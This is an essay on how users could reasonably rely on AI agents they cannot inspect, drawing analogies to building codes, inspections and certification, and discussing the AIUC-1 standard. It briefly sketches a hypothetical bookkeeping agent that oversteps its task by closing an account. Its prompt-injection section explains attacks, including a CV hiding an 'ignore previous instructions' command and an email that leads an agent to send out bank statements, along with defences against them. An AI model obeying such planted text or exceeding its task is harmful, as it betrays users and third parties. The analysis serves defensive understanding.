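# How users of AI agents could reasonably rely on safety they cannot inspect

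## How building occupants are protected, and what the user of an AI agent faces

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending messages, buying goods, editing files or running code, with limited human supervision. Companies offer agents that book travel, keep accounts, answer customers and write software. Anyone who gives an agent a task relies on it, in that they act on the assumption that it will work and will be worse off if it does not. Very few users can check that assumption beforehand. People who have to deal with an agent they did not choose, such as the customers of a firm that runs one, cannot check it either.

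People often rely on things they haven't checked, and buildings are perhaps the most familiar example outside computing. A tenant on the ninth floor has never seen the foundations and could not judge them, but usually has good reason to move in anyway, because the building had to meet a building code, pass a series of inspections and receive a certificate, and its owner has legal duties. This system is called building control. Its details differ between countries and between neighbouring cities, but the order of the steps is much the same across the United States.

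### From drawings to tenancy

Most American building law begins as a model code, which a private body writes and offers to governments. The code has no legal force until a state, county or city adopts it as law, after public hearings and often with amendments to suit local conditions. The International Code Council's *Legal Aspects, Permits and Inspections*, a guide to one of the most widely used model codes, describes this step and those that follow. The stated purpose of the Council's *2021 International Building Code* is to set minimum requirements for a "reasonable level of safety", which is well short of the greatest safety possible.

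With a code in force, the owner of the future building needs a designer, who in New York City must be a state-licensed engineer or architect. The NYC Department of Buildings' *Project Phases & Requirements for Owner* makes the designer responsible for compliance with the code and the zoning rules. But the department's checklist *Commercial, Mixed Use Building* describes the owner as "ultimately responsible for the project", and the designer cannot submit an application without the owner's signature or consent.

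The drawings go to the building department, where plans examiners compare them with the code. In Washington, D.C., according to the DC Department of Buildings' *Overview of Permitting Process*, separate reviewers typically look at zoning, structure, fire protection, wiring, plumbing and energy use. Any of them can put the application on hold, and the department issues the permit only after all of them approve. New York City also offers professional certification, in which the designer vouches for the plans in place of a full examination by the department.

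During construction, inspectors have to come before concrete and plasterboard hide most of what holds the building up and slows a fire. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Section 113 Inspections* has a fairly typical list. An official inspects the footing trenches and the reinforcing steel in them before anyone pours concrete, and later inspects the structural members and their fasteners, the wiring, the pipes and the insulation, each before the next layer covers it. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Required inspections* requires the places where pipes and cables pass through fire-resistant walls to stay visible until an inspector has approved them. The Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety's *What is involved in the building permit process?* summarizes the whole procedure in eight short steps, one of which is to request an inspection before the work is covered.

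The Virginia Administrative Code requires the permit holder to notify the building official when the work reaches an inspection stage, and the official to inspect it. If the official cannot come within two working days, they must accept for review a written report from an approved outside inspector certifying whether the work complies. The permit holder receives written notice of any defect, and must correct it and pass a second inspection before doing any work that would cover it.

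A final inspection follows when construction is complete, and by then the project has produced many documents. The City of Fort Lauderdale's *Certificate of Occupancy Checklist* (2025) includes a certification of how much load the soil can bear, a sealed certificate from a special inspector on projects that need one, and an elevator inspection report for buildings of three storeys or more. The New York City Administrative Code's *Certificates of Occupancy* requires the designer or the construction superintendent to sign a statement that, to the best of their knowledge, the finished building matches the approved drawings and complies with the code. If the department agrees, it issues a certificate of occupancy, which permits people to use the building for a stated purpose. Nobody may legally move in without a permanent or temporary certificate, according to the NYC Department of Buildings'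 *Certificate of Occupancy & Temporary Certificate of Occupancy* (2017).

Once tenants move in, the owner bears the main responsibility for the building's safety. New York City law makes the owner responsible "at all times" for keeping it safe and up to code. Tenants whose landlords neglect repairs can bring a case in the Housing Part of the New York City Civil Court and, when they do, can ask the city to send an inspector.

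The tenant sees very little of this. A New York owner must post a copy of the certificate in a public hall, a corridor or the management office. In Washington an individual apartment does not need its own certificate. The tenant can run the taps, try the lights and notice a blocked exit, and inspectors check some of these things too. The Town of Addison's *Certificates of Occupancy* (2026), a Texas guide mainly for business premises, has inspectors look for exposed wiring and unlit exits. But the soil report, the plans examiner's corrections and the notices of defective work pass between the owner, the designer, the contractor and the department. According to the International Code Council guide, "Occupants expect a building to be safe when they enter," but the procedure it describes gives them no part in deciding whether the building is safe.

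### The parts of an AI agent

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent yet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, defines one simply as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

An AI agent is built around a model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece (a token) at a time. Its developer trained it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, using a vast body of text and practice tasks until the output was good enough, rather than writing down what it should do in each situation. A model on its own only produces text, so to act it needs tools, which are other programs such as a web browser, an email account, a payment service or a company's ledger. Permissions limit what the agent can do with each tool,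 for example whether it can only read the ledger or can also change it. The company that offers the agent gives the model standing instructions, which the user seldom sees, and the user adds a request. Software called a harness connects these parts.

Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon below a certain price. The harness passes the model the standing instructions, the request and a list of tools. The model produces a line of text that calls for a web search. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text, which the model uses to produce the next step, perhaps opening a page. The cycle repeats until the model produces a booking and the harness sends it. Some agents pause for approval before a payment, but others give the user little chance to intervene. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of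 2025 and found that two of the five browser-based ones offered the user no way to take part once a task was under way.

An AI agent usually reaches its user through several companies. The developer trains the underlying model. A deployer turns the model into an agent and offers it to others, or runs it in its own business. The user is the person or firm that gives the agent a task, and an affected person is someone who did not choose the agent but is affected by its actions. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT Agent, but more often different companies fill the two roles. HubSpot, which makes business software, lets its customers build agents by filling in templates, and those agents run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of whom fully controls or sees what the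 other contributed, and they note that the deployer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Nearly all the agents in their survey relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

The Frontier Model Forum treats agent security as a responsibility that all these parties share. Developers can train models to resist attacks, and deployers can restrict what an agent can access and log what it does. Users are also responsible, because the damage from a failure grows with the permissions they grant.

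### Prompt injection

Agents read a lot of text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants commands in that text and the agent obeys them. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) traces this weakness to the way a model receives its input. Everything arrives as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in the sequence marks which parts are instructions to follow and which are only text to read.

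*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant with no access to the system hides text in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the system complies. Databases used to be vulnerable to a similar attack, SQL injection, until programmers learned to send commands and data separately, so that the database would not run data as commands. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never go away entirely. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that OpenAI has conceded much the same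 about its own browser.

The consequences depend on what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent that a user has asked to deal with the night's email. One message contains text that leads the agent to find bank statements in the inbox and send them to the attacker. When OpenAI published this in November 2025, it had not yet seen significant numbers of attackers use the technique. But the following August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to use it against agents.

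Developers defend agents by training models to give trusted instructions priority over anything in a web page, and by running monitors that look for attacks. Filters that block known phrases are weak, because an attacker can always find another wording. David C puts more trust in limits outside the model, such as the rule that an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the stranger. A similar design, called CaMeL, converts the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text from a web page cannot change the commands. The Frontier Model Forum calls this protection deterministic, meaning that it holds every time and does not depend on the model detecting the attack.

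Such limits make an agent less useful. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rule of thumb among practitioners about the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three makes data theft much harder, but an email agent is of little use if it cannot open mail from new customers or send replies.

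### Why the user cannot inspect an agent

Users cannot see most of an agent. Staufer and colleagues classed 23 of their 30 agents as fully closed; the developers of the other seven published the code of the framework around the model. The developers of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models do not release the weights. Publishing them would not help the ordinary user much, because nobody can tell from a file of billions of numbers what the model will do when an invoice arrives in the wrong currency, the way an engineer can tell from a drawing whether a beam is strong enough.

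Developers know far more about their models than users do, but they did not design the behaviour line by line, and they discover much of it by testing. The Frontier Model Forum, which has little reason to exaggerate the problem, describes the failures of models and harnesses as probabilistic and hard to predict. An agent may handle a request well several times and then fail on it. Companies also often keep what they learn from their own tests private. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents.

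The user can still test the agent. Watching it do twenty small tasks will show if it is plainly bad at its job. But those tasks cover a tiny part of what it will meet later, because any web page, email or document it reads, from any source, may alter what it does, and an attacker will choose wording that works. Twenty successful bookings, for example, are some evidence that the agent can handle ordinary bookings, but almost none that it will resist a page written to hijack it.

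### A traveller, a shopkeeper and a tenant

The first of three invented people is a traveller who asks a consumer agent to plan a week away, book the flights and hotel, and pay with a stored card. This is an ordinary use, since Staufer and colleagues found seven agents whose makers advertised tasks such as filling in forms, ordering and booking. The traveller is the user, and the company that offers the agent is the deployer, which may also have trained the model. The agent has all three parts of the trifecta because it holds card details, reads pages written by hotels and anonymous reviewers, and can send money. If it fails, the likely result is a wrong booking or a stolen card number, and most of the loss falls on the traveller, who chose to use it.

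The shopkeeper has given a bookkeeping agent write access to the firm's accounts. It enters invoices, matches them to payments and corrects old entries. The deployer is an accounting-software company, and the developer is another company with which the shopkeeper has no contract. The invoices come from suppliers, so the agent reads text from outsiders every day. An honest mistake could do as much harm as an attack. Many agents keep a memory of earlier work, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a false premise stored there can keep shaping an agent's actions long after its source has gone. The shopkeeper might notice the problem only when the tax return is due. A supplier who goes unpaid in the meantime is an affected person.

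The third person, the tenant, has not chosen an agent. The tenant writes to the landlord about a socket that sparks. An agent that the landlord selected reads the message, judges how urgent it is, and either calls an electrician or puts the request in a queue. The landlord is the agent's user and, because the agent runs in the landlord's business, also a deployer, as is the software company that supplied it. The tenant is an affected person and may not know that an agent is involved. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and that business platforms generally left disclosure to the customer, here the landlord. An inspector approved the wiring behind the socket before the wall was closed, but whether anyone comes to repair it now depends on the agent.

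The traveller, the shopkeeper and the tenant cannot examine the agent, just as the tenant could not examine the building's foundations. The tenant was probably right to move in anyway, because of what other people had done and were still obliged to do. Could all three have similar grounds for relying on an agent, and how much of what they would need is in place in late 2026?

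## When it is reasonable to rely on what you cannot check

A tenant on the ninth floor relies on the building's concrete and steel, the people who inspected them, and the owner who maintains them. People commonly call all of this trust, but philosophers tend to reserve the word for an attitude towards people. The difference matters for AI agents because they are not people but do make choices for their users.

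### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Relying on something means acting as if it will work, and people can rely on almost anything. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular routine as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier describes trust as reliance on another's good will, which leaves a person open to betrayal. People can also go on relying after trust has gone. After a poisoning scare, customers with nowhere else to shop may keep buying food from the same shop because they expect fear of the new security guards to deter poisoners.

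Trustworthiness is a quality of the person or thing being trusted. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, lists honesty, competence and reliability among the things to look for. Trust benefits the person who gives it only if the other party deserves it, and people often trust those who don't. Professional investors, for example, handed billions to Bernard Madoff. Surveys of how many people trust bankers or doctors are therefore little help in deciding which of them to trust. In *What ought we do?*, an interview for the Holberg Prize, O'Neill says that trustworthiness is more important than trust, and that the difficult part is matching trust to trustworthiness.

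Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, apply these ideas to AI. They call a model trustworthy with respect to a "contract" (some stated behaviour) if it can keep to it. Someone trusts the model if they believe this and accept the risk of being wrong. The trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, which they propose testing by changing how good the model is and seeing whether the trust changes too. A company with a large budget may produce both a good model and an attractive interface. A traveller who trusts the company's booking agent because of its interface would trust it just as much if someone secretly made the model worse, so the trust is unwarranted even when the booking goes well. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise accepts that trust can be appropriate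 without being warranted.

Relying on something is justified if it is reasonable given the evidence and the institutions behind that thing, whatever the outcome. Tenants of a properly inspected building have good reason to rely on it, even if it later collapses. Someone who sleeps in a condemned building without being hurt still had no good reason to think it was safe.

### Can an agent betray its user?

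An agent is a harder case than a beam in a tenant's building, because its user gives it discretion and can be betrayed by it as well as let down. Discretion is central to Baier's account of trust, in which trusting others means letting them look after something one cares about and leaving them some choice in how they do it. They can then go wrong by doing too much. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it, which is untrustworthy however kindly he means it. A bookkeeping agent goes wrong in much the same way if it is supposed to match invoices but also closes an account it classes as redundant. Discretion also makes abuse easy to hide. A dishonest plumber can pass off bad work as an honest judgement, and the shopkeeper who finds a strange entry in the ledger may be no better able to tell a reasonable choice from a bad one.

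It is doubtful whether an agent has good or ill will towards anyone. Jacovi and colleagues avoid the question by limiting their account to AI to which the user attributes intentions, and they suggest the word "reliance" for other automation. But that only settles how the user sees the agent. A traveller may feel betrayed by a booking agent, just as people feel betrayed by their cars, even if nothing in the agent turned against them.

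The companies behind an agent are much clearer candidates for trust. Baier includes firms among the things people can trust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, though mainly about individuals, points to a separate literature on groups and institutions. A company can make a promise, learn of a fault and conceal it. If a deployer discovers that its agent leaks bank statements and keeps selling it without a warning, the deployer has betrayed its customers, even if the agent has only failed them. It therefore seems best to speak of relying on agents and of trusting, or not trusting, the people and institutions responsible for them. The rest of the argument does not depend on whether a model could have a will of its own, although a model that had one and hid it would be harder to check.

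Because agents have discretion, those institutions also have to specify what an agent must leave alone, whereas a rule for beams can simply specify a load. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, imagines a grandmother renewing her passport through an agent and lists ten things that could justify her reliance on it. One is a limit on delegation, so that permission to file one form does not let the agent submit others.

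### The argument

The case for relying on an agent without inspecting it can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. A standard exists that makes harm unlikely when an agent meets it.
2. A competent and independent party has checked the agent against that standard.
3. The agent in use is the agent that the party checked.
4. Someone who is able to prevent harm must answer for it, and can pay.

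Therefore it is reasonable to rely on the agent without inspecting it oneself.

Each premise prevents a problem that the others allow. Without an adequate standard, even an honest and careful inspector may approve a building that is unsafe in a fire. Without an outside check, the tenant has only the builder's word. If the builder changes the design after the inspection, the approval doesn't cover the building the tenant lives in. And if nobody has to answer for harm, the owner has little reason to repair the fire escape once the inspector has left, and an injured tenant gets no compensation.

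Jacovi and colleagues reach roughly the first three premises by starting from AI. They describe trust based on a model's outward behaviour as essentially trust in how it was evaluated. The evaluation must therefore be trustworthy as well as the model, which means that the test cases must resemble the user's cases and a good score must show that the model can keep to the contract. Non-experts can rely on the judgement of an expert who has examined the model, as patients do when they choose a doctor from a medical school with strict examinations. The account has no equivalent of the fourth premise because it concerns how well people can anticipate what a model will do, and a promise of compensation is no evidence about that. Alglave, who starts from the user's position, includes both accountability and redress.

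The argument concludes that relying on the building is reasonable, not that the building is safe. All four premises could be true of a building that falls down tomorrow, since the standard only makes harm unlikely and a competent inspector can miss a crack. The worse the harm would be, the less likely it has to be for relying to be reasonable. The argument also assumes that the user has no warning of danger. A tenant who sees a crack widening above the bed can't reasonably keep relying on the certificate.

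Reliance can also rest on grounds other than the four premises. Someone might stay in a cabin that a friend built because they know the friend is careful. But few users know anyone that well at the company that trained the model.

### Does the user have to know?

Suppose two tenants rent identical flats in a city with good building control. One knows roughly how building control works. The other has never heard of a building code and assumes that buildings stay up. They are equally safe, but they may not be equally reasonable in trusting their buildings.

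*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a layperson can rationally believe something on an expert's word, given good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for believing it. This holds even though the layperson may lack the evidence, be unable to gather it, and fail to understand it when it is explained. People who tried to work everything out for themselves would form cruder and less reliable beliefs, so the rational choice is sometimes not to try. This argument covers the informed tenant, who has reason to think that someone examined the foundations, but it doesn't obviously cover the other tenant, who has no thoughts about inspectors.

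Simion and Willard-Kyle are more lenient. They argue that when an operative norm requires someone to do something, people are entitled to trust that person to do it without further reasons, unless something counts against it. On their view, the uninformed tenant may rely on the landlord because the landlord is under an obligation, whether or not the tenant could name it. Because the norm must be operative, a safety policy on a company's website is weak ground for an entitlement if nobody enforces it, even though it may be a norm of some kind.

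Other philosophers think Hardwig underestimates laypeople. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007), rejects the claim that a layperson who relies on an expert has no evidence for the belief. Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), objects to Hardwig calling such reliance blind, and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree, what third parties think of them (including their formal credentials), their interests, and their past record. Interests are often the easiest to find out about. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies.

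A shopkeeper choosing a bookkeeping agent could use most of Goldman's list without understanding how a model works. They could ask who certified the agent, who paid for the audit, and how the auditor's earlier approvals have turned out. But the answers may not be available in a usable form. O'Neill complains that accountability systems often produce information that serves managers and regulators but is of no use to the public. Hospital consent forms, for example, may protect doctors from liability without informing patients.

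Jacovi and colleagues' test suggests an answer to the puzzle of the two tenants. The uninformed tenant has grown up among buildings. If the city's inspectors had stopped working twenty years ago, there would have been fires and collapses, neighbours would have talked about them, and the tenant would be warier. The tenant's confidence therefore depends on building control, even though the tenant has never noticed the connection, and that seems to me enough to make the confidence reasonable.

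A traveller who assumes that any agent on sale must have passed some sort of test is in a worse position. The assumption comes from experience with buildings, cars and medicines, and the traveller would make it just as readily if nobody had tested the agent. So a working system of testing is not quite enough to make reliance reasonable. The user needn't know the system's details, but needs some reason for confidence that would probably be absent if the system didn't exist.

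### A long record of safe use

A sceptic might reply that people move into tall buildings because they hardly ever fall down, not because of codes and certificates. Goldman thinks a past record may be the best evidence a novice has. Much of what only an expert can judge today becomes obvious to everyone later. For example, few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the astronomer got it right.

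For some old structures, the record is probably the main reason to trust them. If a stone bridge has carried traffic for three centuries, people don't need a certificate to know that it can carry a cart. But the tenant's building may have opened last month, so the record that supports trusting it comes from other buildings. Those buildings are a good guide to this one largely because their builders followed similar codes and inspectors checked the same things before the concrete was poured. If a city abolished its inspections, the old record would gradually stop being evidence about its new buildings.

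Agents resemble the new building more than the bridge because the developer may replace the model, the deployer may add a tool, and attackers look for new wording every day. Jacovi and colleagues regard data from actual use as the most representative evidence of how a model behaves, but caution that conditions can shift over time. Some failures also stay hidden, such as a wrong entry in the shopkeeper's ledger. Baier describes the special risk of trust as exposure to this kind of harm, which one has not yet noticed. A year without complaints is good evidence about failures that people notice and report.

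A short record proves little, even about failures the user can see. An agent that causes harm on 2% of its tasks has about a two-in-three chance of completing twenty tasks without causing any. Ruling out a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level would take about 150 harmless tasks in a row, and the result would apply only to similar tasks. A single user will seldom collect that much evidence before relying on the agent for something important. An auditor could, and could also test the agent on kinds of task that ordinary users rarely meet.

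### What a certificate is worth

How much a certificate should reassure a user depends on how good the check is and on which agents applied for it. Suppose that 1,000 agents apply, 20% of them are unsafe, and the check passes 95% of the safe agents and 30% of the unsafe ones. Then 760 of the 800 safe agents and 60 of the 200 unsafe ones pass. A certified agent is therefore unsafe with a probability of 60/820, or 7.3%, almost two thirds lower than the 20% for all applicants.

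The other rows of the table each change one number. In one, a lax auditor passes 90% of unsafe agents instead of 30%. In another, the auditor is still strict, but 40% of applicants are unsafe.

| | Unsafe applicants | Unsafe agents that pass | Certified agents | Certified but unsafe | Chance that a certified agent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 200 of 1,000 | 30% | 820 | 60 | 7.3% |
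| Lax auditor | 200 of 1,000 | 90% | 940 | 180 | 19.1% |
| Worse applicants | 400 of 1,000 | 30% | 690 | 120 | 17.4% |

The user sees the same certificate in all three cases. The lax auditor's certificate barely lowers the user's risk from the 20% they would face if they picked any applicant. With the worse applicants, the check separates safe agents from unsafe ones as well as before and brings the risk down from 40%, but a certified agent is still more than twice as likely to be unsafe as in the original case.

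A second opinion helps only if it doesn't simply repeat the first. If another auditor applied an equally good check to the 820 certified agents, and its mistakes were unrelated to the original auditor's, 722 safe and 18 unsafe agents would pass, and the risk would fall from 7.3% to 2.4%. If the other auditor copied the existing result, the risk would stay at 7.3%. Goldman uses the same kind of probability calculation to prove that a follower's agreement adds nothing to a guru's opinion if the follower would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. Five badges on an agent's web page could likewise all rest on a single set of tests.

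The share of unsafe applicants can also change, and the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" shows how. Buyers who can't tell bad used cars ("lemons") from sound ones will pay only an average price. Owners of sound cars find that too little and stop selling, so the average car on the market gets worse, and the price falls again. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI. Buyers hear much the same promises from careful and careless companies and discount them all, so a company that pays for safety teams and outside testing can't charge more for its product. Professional investors seem to have the same difficulty. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited in the paper, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess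 the risks as good.

The proposed remedy is independent certification, which would let careful companies prove that they are careful. According to the calculation, this works if the check is strict. A lax check gives careful and careless companies almost the same badge, so a company that has spent heavily on safety gains little by applying. If careless companies want the badge most, a voluntary scheme could also attract the wrong applicants. Users therefore need some assurance about the auditor as well as the company.

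### Who guards the guardians?

Users could have someone check the auditor, but that person would need checking too. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, studied how societies deal with this problem when people depend on strangers who may be careless or dishonest. Societies use procedures, entry requirements, policing and insurance-like arrangements. But people also have to trust whoever runs these protections, so each layer creates new opportunities for abuse. When a layer fails, societies usually add another.

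The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 fits the pattern. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million in audit fees and $27 million in consulting fees from Enron in 2000, according to an article in Communications of the ACM that argues for independent audits of AI. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set new rules for auditor independence. The article presents the failure as corrected and financial auditing as a good model for AI. Shapiro's analysis suggests more caution, because the people who enforce the new rules could also fail.

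Adding layers of checking can't end the regress. Hardwig similarly argues that asking one expert to vouch for another extends a layperson's dependence without removing it. O'Neill, in a text on the University of Cambridge website, accepts that the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer, and adds that people need trust precisely because guarantees are incomplete. People justifiably enter buildings without a guarantee at every level, so justified reliance can't require one.

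Hardwig makes a weaker demand that is easier to meet, which is that a chain of experts end with somebody who has the evidence, however many people stand in between. For a building, that person may be the official who saw the reinforcing steel in the trench. It is less clear that anyone has such evidence about an agent, because even the developer knows the model's behaviour largely from samples. This is a more serious difficulty for agents than the regress, which affects buildings just as much.

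The people in the chain should also have different interests, and some of their mistakes should become visible even if nobody reports them. A building department, an insurer and a tenants' lawyer would not all gain from hiding the same defect, and officials cannot hide a building's collapse. *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* (Brennan 2000) quotes David Hume's advice that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave. This is sensible advice for designing a building inspection system, which should still work tolerably well when some of the people in it don't care about the tenant, though it is too gloomy as a description of the inspectors. Baier's shopkeeper may want customers to stay healthy, but will also guard the food to protect profits. Liability for harm gives the companies behind an agent a similar motive.

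### What compensation changes

Suppose a booking agent's help is worth 40 euros to a traveller, but there is a 2% chance that it will lose them 3,000 euros, perhaps by paying for a hotel that does not exist. The expected loss is 60 euros. If the traveller has no claim against anyone, using the agent leaves them 20 euros worse off on average. If they can recover half of any loss, the expected loss falls to 30 euros and they come out 10 euros ahead. They break even if they can recover a third.

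With compensation, two trips in a hundred still go wrong, but someone else bears half the cost. If that is the deployer, it now expects to pay out 30 euros per trip, and a precaution that costs 10 euros per trip and halves the risk will reduce that payout by 15 euros. A party with no control over the agent, such as the bank that issued the card, could refund the traveller the same amount but could not take that precaution. The fourth premise therefore requires someone who can both prevent the harm and pay for it.

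A certificate can make the same bet a good one by lowering the risk itself. Suppose unsafe agents cause the loss on one trip in ten and safe agents never do. If 20% of agents are unsafe, the overall chance of loss is still 2%. Among agents that passed the original check, it is 0.73%, and the expected loss is about 22 euros, so the traveller can sensibly use one even with no prospect of compensation. The expected loss is about 57 euros with the lax auditor and about 52 with the worse applicants, both more than the help is worth.

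These sums are averages, which are a poor guide for people who could not absorb a large loss. A traveller with 3,000 euros in the bank may reasonably turn down a bet that would suit a richer traveller. Compensation that arrives after two years in court may come too late for a shopkeeper who has to pay wages on Friday. Money cannot undo some harms, such as a death or the release of someone's medical records.

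The tenant with the sparking socket is in a worse position than either of them. The landlord benefits from the agent that sorts repair requests, while the tenant bears the risk that it will put an urgent one at the bottom of the queue. A right to compensation would help replace burnt furniture, but it would not protect the tenant from dying in a fire. For that, the tenant needs an agent that is unlikely to misplace an urgent request and somebody who will notice if it does.

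## Safety standards: what a building code contains and what exists for AI agents

The case for relying on an agent without inspecting it starts with a standard that makes harm unlikely if the agent meets it. Building codes make harm from buildings unlikely, at least where officials enforce them. Standards for AI agents also exist, and one covers many of the relevant hazards, but nobody has yet measured how much harm it prevents.

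### What goes into a building code

Building codes work partly because engineers know how their materials behave. Steel of a given grade bends permanently at a known stress. Concrete varies more, so contractors cast samples from the mix delivered to the site. A laboratory crushes the hardened samples, usually after 28 days, to check whether the concrete is as strong as the design assumes.

Engineers can also estimate loads, and codes add a margin. Suppose the floor of a flat weighs 50 pounds per square foot and must carry another 40 of people and furniture, the usual American minimum for homes. A common design rule multiplies the floor's own weight by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6, which gives 60 + 64 = 124. The designer of a steel beam then counts on only 90% of its calculated strength, so the beam needs a calculated strength of about 138 pounds per square foot. This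 is about 50% more than the original load of 90, which allows for poor steel, careless work and overcrowding.

Fire is harder to calculate, so codes rely on standard tests. In the American test for walls, ASTM E119, a furnace heats one side of a sample to about 540°C in five minutes and about 930°C in an hour. The wall gets a one-hour rating if it stays up, lets no flame through and keeps its far side reasonably cool for that hour. Real fires heat up differently, so a one-hour wall may last more or less than an hour in one. But every sample goes through the same test, which makes the ratings comparable, so a code can require a higher rating around an escape staircase than between two bedrooms.

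Many rules in a building code are prescriptive: they fix the solution, such as a maximum height for each step of a stair. Others are performance rules, which fix the result and let the designer choose how to reach it. For example, an engineer might show that fans will keep smoke out of an atrium long enough for everyone to leave. Prescriptive rules are easy to check with a tape measure. Performance rules suit unusual buildings, but the official reviewing the design has to understand the engineer's calculations.

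Codes also change when buildings fail, and many of their rules correct mistakes in earlier editions. Engineers considered welded steel frames among the safest structures in an earthquake until 1994, when the Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles cracked the joints in many of them. Code writers then changed the rules for those joints.

### Evidence that codes reduce harm

Hurricane Andrew destroyed more than 25,000 homes in Florida in 1992, and the state responded with a single, stricter building code for all its counties, which took effect in 2002. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used insurers' records from 2001 to 2010 to compare windstorm losses on homes built before and after the change, adjusting for the winds in each area. It found that the code reduced losses by as much as 72% and that each extra dollar spent on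 construction prevented about six dollars of damage.

The 72% is the top of the study's range, and insured losses leave out deaths and uninsured property. Newer homes also have newer roofs, so it is hard to separate the code's effect from that of age. Still, the code applied to every new home in the state, so the study has the advantage that homes built under the code did not belong only to unusually careful owners.

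Turkey also had a modern earthquake code, revised in 2018. Two earthquakes in the south of the country in February 2023 killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, many of them in buildings that fell far short of the code. Governments had periodically let owners of irregular buildings pay a fee and keep them. An official of the city planners' chamber estimated that up to 75,000 buildings in the earthquake zone had received such an amnesty, the BBC reported. Poor enforcement doesn't explain every collapse, because in some places the ground shook harder than the code assumed. But the pattern extends beyond Turkey. Ambraseys and Bilham (2011), in *Corruption Kills*, calculated that 83% of deaths from building collapse in earthquakes over the previous 30 years occurred in countries that were more corrupt than their incomes would predict.

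The Florida result therefore estimates the effect of a code that inspectors enforce. It provides little evidence about what the same code would achieve if builders could ignore it.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The closest thing to a building code for AI agents is AIUC-1, a private standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Companies adopt it voluntarily, often because business customers have started asking how they govern their agents. The version released on 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in force across six domains. AIUC included that version in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

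| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authorized privileges |
| Safety | 12 | Have outsiders test for harmful outputs |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name someone to approve each important change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against help with cyberattacks |

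Each requirement has controls, which are more specific measures for meeting it. The data, security, safety and reliability domains alone have 124 controls. A company "should" carry out 78 of these and "may" carry out the other 46. For example, to meet the requirement on tools, the company behind a bookkeeping agent should restrict the agent to approved functions, check the details of each action before it runs, cap the agent's transactions and keep a log. The company may also require a person to approve sensitive actions.

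AIUC treats as optional some measures that a user might expect, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users pause, stop or redirect the agent. An agent could apparently earn the certificate without giving the shopkeeper a way to interrupt it while it does the accounts.

Sigman (2026), a manager at Schellman, a firm that audits companies against the standard, describes the certification process in *What is AIUC-1?*. A company seeking certification first chooses which agents to submit, usually starting with the riskiest. AIUC's staff look for gaps and help the company close them, then test the agent against realistic attacks and other hazards, including prompt injection, data leaks, invented facts and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes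 the auditor's role as assessing governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC does the technical testing and also issues the certificate, which could create conflicts of interest.

The amount of testing varies. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 technical tests of aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG's staff to collect their expertise. Fieldguide (2026), which makes agents for auditors, said the certification involved thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

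AIUC-1 also calls for new outside tests at least every three months. They cover resistance to attack, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, invented facts, tool use and any further risks the company has identified. By requiring repeated tests, the standard goes further than building control usually does. Nobody retests a building's concrete every quarter, but AI agents face attackers who change their methods.

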